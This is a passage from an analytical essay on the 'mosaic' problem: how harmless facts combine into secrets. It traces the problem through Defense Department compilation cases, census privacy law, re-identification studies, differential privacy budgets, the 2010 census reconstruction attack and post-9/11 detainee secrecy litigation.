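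His objection is strongest when the items are already public. For several years the Defense Department published indexes of the unclassified titles of its research reports, including secret ones. It then began to classify the indexes because they seemed to reveal the direction of military research. In *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976) a court ordered the department to release every unclassified entry, which in practice meant the entire index. Twenty years earlier, a committee of retired senior officers under Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary of defense, had called classifying such compilations an attempt "to do the impossible".

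When a later case about the same series reached a federal appeals court in 1987, the judges accepted that a compilation could be secret. But they sent the case back for the trial court to find out, among other things, whether public libraries held a catalogue with many of the same entries. This was a sensible question, because the answer would show whether secrecy could still achieve anything, but it had little effect on the outcome. By the time the case returned to the trial court, the department had replaced the bulletins with a publication that left out some of the information, and the court refused to release the old ones.

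The objection is weaker when the items are unclassified but nobody outside the government has them. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter asked for the Army's ratings of all 168 major combat units in four resource areas. An Army regulation described a single unit's ratings as unclassified, though the Army said this meant only the raw data. The Army argued that the complete set was secret because it showed the Army's combat potential. The trial judge was not persuaded, because different people could request the ratings one unit at a time.

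This is an early example of splitting, which means dividing a project into parts that each pass a rule the whole would fail. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt "at a very early stage" and refused. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Army, relying on sworn statements from generals that the Army had always treated the ratings as classified. Right after it first refused the reporter, the Army had also changed its regulation to classify the ratings of single units. Quist would later recommend the same remedy, and the change suggests that the Army did not want to depend on noticing attempts at splitting.

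Classifying a compilation can therefore protect a secret as long as the agency controls the individual facts and tracks which ones it has released. The protection fails as soon as two offices answer two requests without comparing them.

Sometimes an agency cannot practically classify the keystone. The contractor delivering Alder's antennas has to tell a haulage firm, a crane operator and perhaps the local council when they will arrive. If the date were classified, all of them would need clearances before the delivery could happen. The Air Force might reasonably leave the notice unclassified and classify only the table. That would protect the schedule from careless readers, but not from a foreign intelligence service willing to collect nine notices.

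### Quantity, effort and expert selection

The keystone principle assumes that some pieces matter more than others. Quist mentions a puzzle from a 1982 article in which they don't. The location of one missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 are classified, and the puzzle is whether to classify a list of 23, 498 or 499. Any silo can replace any other in the list, so no single location is the key. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission addressed a similar problem with records of small shipments that together revealed a significant total. It told its staff to classify enough of the records that nobody could assemble a revealing number of unclassified ones. That is workable, but somebody has to choose a threshold below which the rule does not apply, and the silo example gives no reason to prefer one number to another.

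Under the added-association test, quantity matters only when it reveals something new, such as a total output figure that appears in none of the shipping records. Completeness can also reveal something new, because a reader who knows that a list of silos is complete knows there are no others. Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed officials to classify the fact that a compilation was complete for its purpose.

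A related question is whether many low-level secrets add up to a higher-level one. Quist tried scoring the damage from disclosure as 1 for a Confidential item, 100 for a Secret one and 10,000 for a Top Secret one. On that scale, a hundred different Confidential items should together be classified Secret. The items would have to be really different, since a hundred access codes for the same computer are worth little more than one.

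He found the rule sound in theory but recommended against it. If one report contained 60 Confidential items and another contained 50 more, an employee cleared only for Confidential material could read either report but would hold Secret information after reading both. The security office would then have to upgrade the employee's clearance or penalise whoever supplied the second report. Applying the rule would depend on everything the employee had read, which no marking on a document can take into account.

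Quist also considered whether the labour of compiling should count as a reason to classify the result. Officials classify some scientific data that an adversary could work out without help, if doing so would take substantial effort. A guideline from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, set the threshold at 15 person-years. Quist would not extend this reasoning to lists a clerk could put together, and he pointed out that most American courts did not grant copyright for labour alone.

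The effort needed to make a compilation is not part of the added-association test either, but it can matter because it delays anyone who has to repeat the work. The radar schedule is sensitive only until December. If a foreign service needed a year to find the nine notices, classifying the table would keep the schedule secret for as long as it was sensitive. The case for protecting a laborious compilation gets weaker as searching and sorting become easier.

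An expert's selection is different, because the expert adds information. Someone who picks the reliable measurements out of a contradictory literature tells the reader which ones to trust, which the reader could not learn from any one of the original papers. Quist agrees that officials may classify such a document if the added information is secret or becomes secret when linked to the rest. In *The Progressive* case, Judge Warren gave weight to the same kind of skill.

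NASA's definition covers only pre-existing items, so officials judge an expert's written comments in the ordinary way, as new information. A selection without comments is harder to handle. If a chemist lists just five compounds out of five hundred, the sensitive fact is that these five belong together, but no single line states it, so there is no particular line to mark. The added-association test handles this case better than the keystone principle, which would require someone to classify facts that had been in textbooks for decades.

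### Classification with AI tools

Pentagon officials faced questions about AI and compilations before they had a policy on the subject. At a symposium in February 2024, someone asked Xavier Lugo, who led the department's generative AI task force, about language models revealing classified information by combining unclassified data. According to DefenseScoop (2024), Lugo said he had already answered the question about five times that day. He said he could not yet officially call it a problem, but he was fairly confident it could happen because people already struggled with aggregation before generative AI.

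The government's main guidance since then concerns what employees put into AI systems. In March 2026, ISOO (2026) confirmed that Executive Order 13526 and its implementing rules apply to AI. It prohibited agency staff from entering classified information into systems that connect to the internet or to other environments not approved for such material. The guidance contains no instructions on compilations. An employee may, in good faith, enter nine unclassified delivery notices and ask for a summary. If the summary shows when the radar stations will start work, the employee has created a classified compilation on an unapproved system, and may not realize it until reading the summary.

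The Pentagon also wants AI to help with classification itself. In August 2026 the Air Force asked companies for ideas about its Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-assisted tools for managing classification under the existing order and regulations (IC News, *Air Force posts ACME RFI*). On 5 October the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a small trial within six months. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that ACME will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions if the trial succeeds. The Air Force's request described hundreds of officials working with outdated programs and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

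Lawrence also warns that such a system may speed up the "aggregate" effect of declassifying information piece by piece. That depends on what the software compares. If it only checks each document against a guide, it will clear all nine radar notices faster than a person would. If it also compares each notice with everything the department has already released, it could flag the delivery that completes the schedule, which few human reviewers have the time or the records to do. If no guide covers the connection, the regulation still requires an official with original classification authority to decide.

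## Computer records and the arithmetic of privacy loss (1983–2023)

An official who classifies a table of unclassified facts protects the government from people who might combine them. By the 1980s, governments were using computers to combine facts about their own citizens. The highest courts of West Germany and the United States both concluded that gathering facts into one file could harm a person even if no single fact did. Neither court had a way to measure that harm. Computer scientists later found one, but it works only for answers drawn from a defined dataset.

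### The German census

West Germany planned a census for the spring of 1983, its first since 1970. Parliament had passed the census law unanimously, according to freiheitsfoo's *Census Act, BVerfGE 65, 1* (2013), an annotated translation of the later judgment on the law. Residents had to give details including their date of birth, marital status, religion, employer, main source of income, means of transport to work and rent, and risked a fine if they refused. Most of these details were not very intimate. But section 9 also let municipalities use the answers to correct their registers of residents, and let the statistical offices pass individual answers, without names, to other authorities. Frohman's *Only Sheep Let Themselves Be Counted* is about the boycotts that opponents organised against this census and its 1987 replacement.

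In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, the judges derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution. It lets people decide, in principle, who learns facts about them and how others use those facts. The judges reasoned that computers now let officials keep a fact for ever, retrieve it in seconds and combine it with other collections into "partial or practically complete personality profiles", which the person concerned could not check. People who don't know what the authorities have recorded about them may also become cautious and, for example, stay away from a demonstration. That can harm democracy as well as the individual, even before any official misuses the file.

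The judges concluded that once data was processed automatically, nobody could assume that any piece of it was insignificant. How sensitive a fact is depends on why it is collected and what officials can link it to.

Despite that principle, the court upheld all the challenged census questions. It found that officials could build personality profiles from the answers only by linking them to other authorities' records, for instance through a single identity number for each citizen. To restrict such linking, the court struck down most transfers to other authorities and the use of census answers to correct the registers. Removing the names was not enough, because the recipients could easily work out whom the remaining details described. The court also required safeguards such as deleting names and addresses as early as possible and keeping census workers out of their own neighbourhoods.

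A legislature could apply this aggregate judgement because it governed the joining of files and did not require anyone to assess each fact. But the court allowed free use of the data once the statistical offices had made it effectively anonymous, and anonymising data turned out to be much harder than removing names and addresses.

### The FBI's rap sheets

The American case was about an existing file, an FBI "rap sheet", which lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. The FBI compiles rap sheets from what local, state and federal police send in, according to FIRE's *United States Department of Justice et al. v. Reporters Committee*. At the time it had them on about 24 million people. They sometimes contain mistakes, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

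A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the rap sheets of the Medico brothers. A state crime commission had said that criminals dominated the family's company. The FBI released the files of Phillip and Samuel Medico after they died but refused to release the file of Charles, the last living brother. The requesters sued under FOIA in 1979, and the case took ten years.

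A reporter could have found Charles Medico's arrests at local courthouses, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press* points out. All nine justices nevertheless ruled for the FBI in the Supreme Court's *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of Press* (1989). Justice Stevens contrasted records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations around the country with a computerised summary in one place. The effort of locating and searching scattered records gives people some privacy even in public facts. The Court called this protection practical obscurity, and releasing the summary would remove it.

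Against the privacy interest, the Court weighed only the public's interest in learning what the government does, and found that a private citizen's criminal record reveals little about that. It applied this reasoning to rap sheets as a class, rather than requiring a separate decision for each person. The Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called the ruling a "strikingly broad victory."

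Practical obscurity is a better argument for privacy than for official secrecy. The people most likely to hurt Charles Medico with his record were neighbours, employers and business partners, and few of them would search courthouses across Pennsylvania to find it, as a foreign intelligence service might.

The main objection is that the doctrine hides public records. Each entry on a rap sheet describes something that police officers or judges did in the public's name, and anyone may read it at the courthouse. Withholding the summary means that only people who can pay an investigator can use that right. Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, also points out that the Court defined the public interest narrowly. The reporters wanted to know whether Medico's family's company had won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Justice Blackmun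 agreed with the result but objected to a rule for all rap sheets, giving the example of a candidate for Congress recently convicted of tax fraud.

Practical obscurity also depends on how much effort a search takes. If a county puts its court records online, the same arrest becomes less obscure even though the law has not changed. The justices were confident that a national summary differed from records found by searching individual courthouses, but they had no measure for judging cases in between.

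### How few facts identify a person

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) measured how little anonymity remains after names are deleted from a file. Many American states collected hospital records and shared or sold them without names or addresses, but often with each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three details beside each voter's name and address. Anyone with both files could match them and attach names to diagnoses. Sweeney had used this method in 1997 to find the medical records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

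To estimate how many Americans were exposed, she used 1990 census counts for eight age bands in every postcode. She compared the number of residents in each band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. The band from 19 to 24, for example, has 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 combinations. If no more than 4,380 people of that age lived in a postcode, she counted all of them as probably unique, and if more did, she counted none. In total, she counted 216 million of 248 million people, or 87%, as probably unique. The share fell to 53% when she used the town instead of the postcode, and to 18% when she used the county.

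Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and found that only 61% of people were unique in 1990 and 63% in 2000. He used counts for each single year of age and assumed that births are spread evenly across the year. If *n* people of the same sex and age live in a postcode, the chance that a given person shares a birthday with none of the others is (364/365)^(*n*−1). For 170 women aged 40, that is 63%. A rougher calculation by the mathematician Cook, which assumes an average postcode of 25,000 people and 56,940 possible combinations of sex and birth date, gives about 64%.

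Golle could not explain the gap, though he suspected that the 1990 figures for postcodes were too coarse. Sweeney's counting rule probably explains part of the gap. If exactly 4,380 people share 4,380 combinations, her rule counts all of them as unique, but by chance only about 37% would have a combination to themselves. The rule errs the other way in very crowded postcodes, because it counts nobody there as unique. Golle's figure is therefore the better estimate, and it is still a majority of the population.

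He also found that the risk depends heavily on how detailed the data is. With the year of birth instead of the full date, the share of people who are uniquely identifiable falls from 63% to 0.2%. This supports the Future of Privacy Forum's reply, in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, that such demonstrations do not discredit the removal of identifying details in general.

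Even when a person's record is unique, an attacker still needs a list with the right name on it to identify them. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, describes a test on volunteers who had put their DNA data online. About 579 of them had given their postcode, birth date and sex. Sweeney's team named 241 of these, or 42%, and 97% of the names were right if nicknames counted. More recently, language models have begun to identify people from ordinary writing, without structured data to match.

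### From totals back to people

Statistical agencies believed they could avoid this problem by publishing totals instead of records. According to *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), for half a century they protected tables of totals less strictly than files about individuals. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* why totals can fail to protect individuals.

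Suppose a clinic will say how many people in a group have a certain illness, but only for groups of at least three. Four colleagues are among its patients, and someone asks three questions:

- Ann, Ben and Cara: two have it.
- Ann, Ben and Dev: one has it.
- Ann, Cara and Dev: two have it.

No single answer shows who is ill, but together they do, despite the clinic's minimum group size. The first two groups differ only in that Dev replaces Cara, and the count falls by one, so Cara has the illness and Dev does not. The third group has two cases. Cara is one and Dev is not the other, so Ann is. Ann and Cara account for both cases in the first group, so Ben is healthy.

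The clinic could add small errors to its answers. If each count might be wrong by one, these three would prove nothing. But an attacker who can ask many more questions can overcome small errors, because every patient appears in many answers, and a wrong guess about many patients will contradict some of them. Dinur and Nissim proved that someone with enough answers can recover almost every entry in a column of *n* yes-or-no records unless the errors are of the order of the square root of *n*, or around 100 for 10,000 patients. Any agency that gives many accurate answers about the same people therefore reveals their records, whichever questions it allows.

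### A budget for privacy loss

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published a way to measure how much each answer gives away. It applies to any procedure that adds randomness to its answers. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one person's record. A procedure *M* has differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set of results *S*,

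Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

Changing one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so the published result would have been nearly as likely whatever that person's record contained. When ε is 5, the factor is about 148, so the privacy guarantee is weak.

The holder of the data can answer a counting question by adding a random number from a Laplace distribution to the true count. The average size of this error is 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the count is off by 10 on average, which hardly matters for a city but makes the figure useless for a family.

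Under the composition rule, the privacy losses from several answers add up. If one answer has parameter ε₁ and a second, with fresh noise, has ε₂, then one person's record can change the probability of any given pair of answers by a factor of at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂). The data holder can therefore set a privacy budget, a fixed limit on the total loss over all answers drawn from the dataset, and subtract each answer's ε from it.

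Suppose the clinic sets a budget of 1 and answers ten questions at 0.1 each. An attacker knows every patient's record except Ann's and starts with even odds on whether she is ill. The table shows the most that the answers can raise the attacker's belief that she is ill.

| Questions answered | Budget spent | Largest possible odds | Belief that Ann is ill, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 to 1 | 52.5% |
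| 2 | 0.2 | 1.22 to 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 62% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% |

The clinic must then refuse an eleventh question or repeat an earlier answer. Repeating an answer uses none of the budget because it reveals nothing new. The clinic can also divide the budget unevenly, allotting 0.5 to the most important question and 0.056 to each of the other nine. The most important count is then off by 2 on average and the others by 18. But if the clinic used 1 on every question, the total would be 10 and the guarantee would allow odds of about 22,000 to 1.

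An attacker gains nothing here by splitting a revealing question into ten harmless ones, because the privacy loss from each is added to the total. Nobody at the clinic has to recognise what the ten answers reveal together.

### The 2010 census, reconstructed

The Census Bureau tested whether such attacks worked on its own tables. It had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps. It protected privacy mainly by swapping some households' records between places. The Bureau considered the swapped file too sensitive to release and published only a 10% sample of individual records that identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it calculated its block tables from the whole swapped file.

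Abowd and colleagues begin with a block in Yankton, South Dakota, that had one resident. One table gives the person's race as white, another adds that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. Together the tables reproduce his record. The tables for a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, are less direct, but only one set of 16 records fits them all. Just one of the 16 is a man aged 67 to 69, so a neighbour who knows his age can learn the race and ethnicity on his record.

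The researchers had a computer solve the same kind of puzzle for the whole country, using 34 of the 180 sets of tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, they proved that only one set of records, with ages grouped into 38 bands, fitted the tables. Without two of the 34 sets, those blocks would have been home to only 83 million people. Adding the two sets therefore determined the records of another 14 million people, although both contain only totals and describe no individual.

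To attach names, the researchers matched the records with commercial databases of the time. They linked 166 million people to a race and ethnicity, then checked the results against the confidential census answers. The results were correct for 68 million people, or 41%. When the researchers assumed an attacker who knew exactly who lived where, the results were correct for 208 million people, or 78%.

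Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued in 2022 that the method behind these totals did little better than chance. A person who ignores the reconstruction and guesses the most common race and ethnicity in each block is right 46% of the time with the commercial data, which is more often than the attack.

Abowd and colleagues accept the comparison but say the relevant measure is how much an attacker learns only because a particular person answered the census. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of people identified as white, so anyone can make a good guess about a resident who never answered, and that guess isn't a breach of confidentiality. The researchers therefore looked at 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours in race or ethnicity, had a unique combination of sex and age band in their block, and lived where only one reconstruction was possible. With perfect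 background knowledge, the attack linked 2.4 million of them and was correct for 95%, compared with 2.5% for guessing the most common answer.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would give people different identities. This was a fair challenge to the Bureau's early results, which rested on a single reconstruction. The objection does not hold for the 97 million people covered by the proof. For the country as a whole, the later study shows that no alternative reconstruction could change more than about a fifth of the records, ignoring differences in exact age within an age band.

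The critics were right that the headline totals overstated the risk. The better evidence shows a real breach for about 2.3 million people, less than 1% of the population, and for only 560,000 if the attacker has to rely on the commercial data. The attack used under a fifth of the published table sets and nothing about households, so a determined attacker could do more. However, race and ethnicity are often visible to neighbours. The researchers, all Bureau employees or contractors when they did the work, suggest that similar methods might expose an adopted child or an overcrowded flat, but they did not test this.

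### The new method and the dispute over it

For 2020 the Bureau replaced swapping with a system based on differential privacy. Abowd and colleagues tested the alternatives on the 2010 data. The table shows how the attacker, again with perfect background knowledge, would have fared against the same 3.4 million people.

| Protection or method of guessing | People linked | Race and ethnicity right |
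|---|---|---|
| Tables as published in 2010 | 2.4 million | 95% |
| Swapping half of all households | 2.0 million | 78% |
| The 2020 system | 0.7 million | 22% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's population | 2.4 million | 20% |

Under the 2020 system, the attacker did little better than guessing. Withholding the risky figures, as the Census Bureau did in 1980, would have removed up to 88% of the block tables that states need to draw voting districts.

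In the spring of 2021 the Bureau offered two trial versions of the data with different privacy-loss budgets, or values of epsilon. One had a budget of 10.3 for people and 1.9 for housing, and the other had 4.0 and 0.5, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). In June the Bureau settled on 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing, a total of 19.61. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* explains that most of the increase was used to make population, race and ethnicity counts more accurate for areas larger than a block. The Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool* compared epsilon to a dial and reported that the Bureau had turned it towards accuracy after criticism of earlier versions.

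Under the basic definition, a budget of 17.14 would let the odds about a person shift by a factor of 28 million, which is almost no guarantee. The Bureau used a variant of the definition, one of several that the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) sets out, so its budget is not strictly comparable to one under the basic definition. Even so, the best evidence that the 2020 system protects people is its performance against this particular attack, not the mathematical guarantee.

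Alabama sued in March 2021, before the Bureau had published any figures for districts. The state argued in *Alabama v. Department of Commerce* that it was entitled to real counts, not deliberately altered ones, and that the new method was delaying them. In June three federal judges refused to stop the Bureau because they found the alleged harm from the noise too speculative. Alabama dropped the case in September, so no court decided whether the method was lawful.

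In another case that year, a foundation asked the Bureau how many people in places such as dormitories and prisons it had added to each state's count by estimate. Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, argued in a sworn statement (2021) that confidentiality law forbade releasing even these state totals. This looks much like an intelligence agency's mosaic claim, and a sceptical judge might well treat it as one. But the Bureau can support such a claim by calculating what exact totals add to its earlier releases, whereas the CIA in *Halperin* could not say which other facts would make a lawyer's bill dangerous.

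A student group's challenge to the Bureau's 2020 methods failed twice in 2026, first because it came too late and then for lack of standing, and is now on appeal at the Supreme Court, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. On 4 June 2026, the Secretary of Commerce restricted the Bureau to older methods of protection. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, predicts less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. She helped invent the method the order rules out, but the Bureau's test of the 1980 approach supports her prediction. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) also warns that the Bureau may publish less.

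### What a running total requires

Courts had accepted that harmless facts can become harmful together, but they had no way to calculate the combined effect. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on the privacy loss from each answer and keeps an exact running total of those limits. Unlike an agency making a mosaic claim, the clinic does not have to guess what else an attacker knows, because the guarantee limits the privacy loss its answers add regardless of that knowledge.

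The arithmetic depends on a defined dataset. The clinic knows whose records it holds and what it means to change one of them. An intelligence agency has no defined set of facts that could reveal its secrets. Someone may infer the date when a radar station opens from a delivery notice, a job advertisement or a photograph, and no rule assigns an epsilon to each. Adding noise often does not help the agency either. A count of patients is still informative when it is off by ten, but an agency cannot answer a FOIA request with a slightly altered contract.

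One party must also answer every query, or everyone who answers must share one privacy budget. If a hospital, a tax office and the Census Bureau each use a budget of 1 on the same person, that person's total privacy loss may reach 3 without any of them knowing. A single limit must cover all questioners combined. If the clinic gave each questioner a separate budget, ten friends could pool their answers and learn ten times as much as the clinic intended to reveal to anyone. A company that kept a separate budget for each user of an AI system would have the same problem, since users can open second accounts or turn to a competitor.

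The arithmetic also doesn't determine how large the budget should be. The Census Bureau could calculate how much privacy loss each table added, but it chose a budget of 19.61 by weighing the privacy of people who answered the census against the needs of people who draw voting districts.

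## Secrecy claims and detention cases after September 11 (2001 to today)

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government made mosaic claims about people it had arrested. It could not support these claims with a calculation, as the Census Bureau could when it measured what each new table revealed about the people in it. The government first argued that terrorists could learn too much from a list of the detainees' names. A few years later, in cases about prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, it argued that many weak pieces of evidence could together justify holding a man. Judges could better assess the later argument because they had all the pieces of evidence before them.

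### The detainees' names

While investigating the attacks, officials interviewed more than a thousand people and detained many of them. The immigration service held over 700 for breaking immigration law, and only 74 of them were still in custody in June 2002. The government held another 134 people on federal criminal charges and an undisclosed number as material witnesses, people whom a judge lets the government detain so that they can testify.

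On 29 October 2001 the Center for National Security Studies and other groups made a FOIA request for each detainee's name and lawyer, the dates and places of arrest and detention, and the reasons for them. They cited press reports that the government was jailing people without probable cause and interfering with their right to a lawyer. The government withheld most of this information under Exemption 7(A), which protects investigations from interference. James Reynolds, who ran the Justice Department's terrorism section, swore that the names might reveal the "focus and scope" of the investigation and so help terrorists counteract it.

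In August 2002 Judge Gladys Kessler ordered the government to release the detainees' names, except for those who asked to stay anonymous. She held that an agency could make a mosaic claim only about classified information, under Exemption 1, and that Exemption 7(A) required the government to assess each disclosure individually. She let the government withhold the dates and places.

In *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003), the D.C. Circuit reversed her order by two votes to one, with Judge Tatel dissenting. Judge Sentelle, for the majority, reasoned that a terrorist organisation knows roughly where its members were in September 2001. If it compared that knowledge with a complete list of detainees, it could see where investigators were looking, which of its people they had found and which they had missed. This mosaic claim is fairly specific, since Sentelle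 identifies the pieces, who holds them and what they would reveal. It also depends on the list being complete, because the organisation would learn very little from a member's absence from a partial list.

Sentelle also removed the limit that Kessler had set. He wrote that deference depends on the danger to national security, not on which exemption an agency invokes. The government could therefore make a mosaic claim about records that no official had classified. He supported this with the passages about trivial-looking facts and "the whole picture" from *Sims* and *Halperin*, both CIA cases.

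The requesters pointed out that terrorist groups probably already knew which of their members were in custody. Sentelle replied that the court had "no way of assessing that likelihood" and that an official list would at least confirm what the groups knew. The requesters also argued that detainees were free to identify themselves. Sentelle found it telling that so few had, and suggested that the detainees might be afraid. He also counted the size of the request against the requesters, who wanted every name, because he thought even one innocuous-looking name could be of great use to al-Qaeda. If one name could be that useful, a requester would gain nothing by asking for fewer.

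Judge Tatel accepted that the government could probably keep some of the information secret. He objected that it had treated all the detainees alike, although Reynolds had conceded that some were innocent and had no useful information. Tatel listed six men whose names had appeared in *The Washington Post* and asked what terrorists could learn from such names if the men had no connection to terrorism. Sentelle had suggested that innocent detainees might have belonged to the same mosques as the hijackers. Tatel replied that, if so, an official should say it under oath, because the court had only a newspaper article about one man.

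He also doubted that the list would accurately show where the investigation was focused. It covered people the government had detained, but not the much larger number it had only questioned. If agents detained two people in Detroit and questioned a thousand in Chicago, a reader of the list would wrongly conclude that the investigation was focused on Detroit.

Finally, Tatel wanted the government to justify withholding each kind of information separately. Reynolds had given no reason for withholding release dates, and the government had already published them for people held on criminal charges. A release date means little alone, but the requesters wanted to build their own mosaic by combining it with the arrest date to show how long the government had kept someone in jail.

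Tatel made the stronger argument about the evidence, but sorting the names carries a risk that he did not discuss. If the government published only the names of people it had cleared, anyone who knew that a friend had been arrested and did not find him on the list would learn that investigators were still interested in him. That is a reasonable ground for refusing to release a partial list. Reynolds could have explained it in a private statement to the judge, a procedure that Tatel proposed for sensitive explanations of this kind.

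The Department of Justice's *Statement of Attorney General John Ashcroft* (2003) welcomed the ruling because it would keep terrorists from getting a "virtual roadmap" to the investigation. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2003) objected that the majority had also repeated official assurances that every detainee had access to a lawyer. The Justice Department's own Inspector General had since raised serious questions about those assurances. This problem was more basic than a doubtful forecast of harm, because outsiders who had the names could have asked the detainees whether they could see a lawyer. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2003) opposed a further appeal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

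### Closed deportation hearings

The government had also given the court a sworn statement that Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, had written for a different dispute, over closed deportation hearings. Soon after the attacks, the chief immigration judge, Michael Creppy, had ordered his colleagues to close every deportation hearing that the Justice Department designated "special interest". They had to exclude the press and the detainee's family, and could not confirm that a case was on the docket. Newspapers in Michigan and New Jersey sued, and two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about six weeks apart.

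Both courts applied a Supreme Court test developed for criminal trials, based on whether a type of hearing has traditionally been open and whether openness helps it work well. In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), the Sixth Circuit held that the blanket closure violated the First Amendment. The case arose because two Detroit newspapers and a congressman wanted to attend Rabih Haddad's hearings. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. Ashcroft*, the court objected that the order was too broad and did not require immigration judges to make findings specific to each case. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quotes the opinion's best-known line, "Democracies die behind closed doors."

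In its *Statement of Barbara Comstock, Director of Public Affairs* (2002), the Department of Justice noted that the court had recognised a compelling interest in closing hearings that could help terrorists evade detection. The department disagreed with the court only about how many hearings it could close at once.

The Third Circuit upheld the same order in October. In *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, Chief Judge Becker (2002) relied heavily on Watson's statement. Watson had argued that how one person entered the United States might reveal nothing, but that the same fact about everyone in the special interest cases would show a terrorist group "what works and what doesn't". He also argued against deciding case by case whether to close hearings, because immigration judges could not see the mosaic and a government request to close one hearing would itself suggest that the case mattered.

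Becker conceded that these claims were "to some degree speculative", since there was no concrete evidence that closed hearings had prevented an attack or would do so. He deferred anyway, because senior officials had made the claims and nobody had rebutted them. Judge Scirica dissented. He agreed that the government might well need to close many of these hearings, but thought immigration judges should decide whether to close them case by case, giving substantial weight to national security.

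Watson's worry about the tell-tale request has some force, and closing every hearing does avoid it. But the order was a poor way to keep facts from terrorists. When the newspapers sued, detainees and their lawyers could still repeat whatever they had heard at a hearing. A detainee who was a terrorist could therefore have told his organisation what evidence the government had, while a reporter could not find out whether the hearing had taken place. A regulation of May 2002 let immigration judges order detainees and their lawyers to keep silent where necessary, so the government could protect sensitive evidence without closing every hearing.

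The Supreme Court refused to hear the New Jersey case in May 2003, and the Clearinghouse reports that the Sixth Circuit declined to reconsider its own ruling. The two appeals courts therefore remained in conflict.

### Pozen's critique and the government's answer

David Pozen, then a Yale law student, wrote in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) that agencies had used the theory for years with little notice. After the attacks, he wrote, they pressed it harder to see how much secrecy courts would allow. He calls their claims unfalsifiable and thinks they conflict with FOIA and invite abuse.

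The detainee case shows what he means by unfalsifiable. The court did not know what terrorist groups already knew, and it counted that uncertainty in the government's favour. Under FOIA the agency has the burden of proof, so uncertainty ought to count against the agency.

The theory is easy to abuse because an agency trying to avoid embarrassment can make the same claim as one protecting an informant. WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, a radio item about Pozen's article, reports his view that this weakness is inherent in the theory. Schulhofer, in *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act*, gives examples of far-fetched claims that courts have accepted. In 2005 judges let the CIA withhold its total budget for 1947 and the intelligence briefings President Johnson received in the 1960s. Another court let the CIA withhold everything it had gathered from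 public sources, reasoning that an official sorting out the harmless items might miss a clue that a foreign intelligence service would catch.

The mosaic theory conflicts with the text of FOIA as well as its spirit. The duty to release the harmless parts of a record means little if any harmless passage can be treated as part of a mosaic. Judicial deference is also hard to reconcile with the 1974 amendments. Schulhofer recounts that senators struck out a proposal that judges should ask only whether a classification had a "reasonable basis", and that Congress ignored President Ford's offer of the same test as a compromise. Yet most courts now apply roughly that test. Schulhofer adds that American judges have forced the release of important national security information more often than one might expect, so the deference is strong but not complete.

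Tatel's dissent, written two years before Pozen called for closer scrutiny, already contained workable tests for it. A judge following him would require the agency to:

- divide the information into categories and explain how the release of each would cause harm;
- show that the harm is reasonably likely, and not merely possible;
- explain why its own earlier releases of similar facts did not cause the same harm;
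- have a responsible official swear to these explanations, in private if necessary, instead of leaving them to its lawyers.

The government answered such demands with the Cold War arguments for deference. Sentelle wrote that the United States faced an enemy "just as real" as its Cold War opponents, whose capabilities judges could not explore. But officials can still explain the danger to a judge in private.

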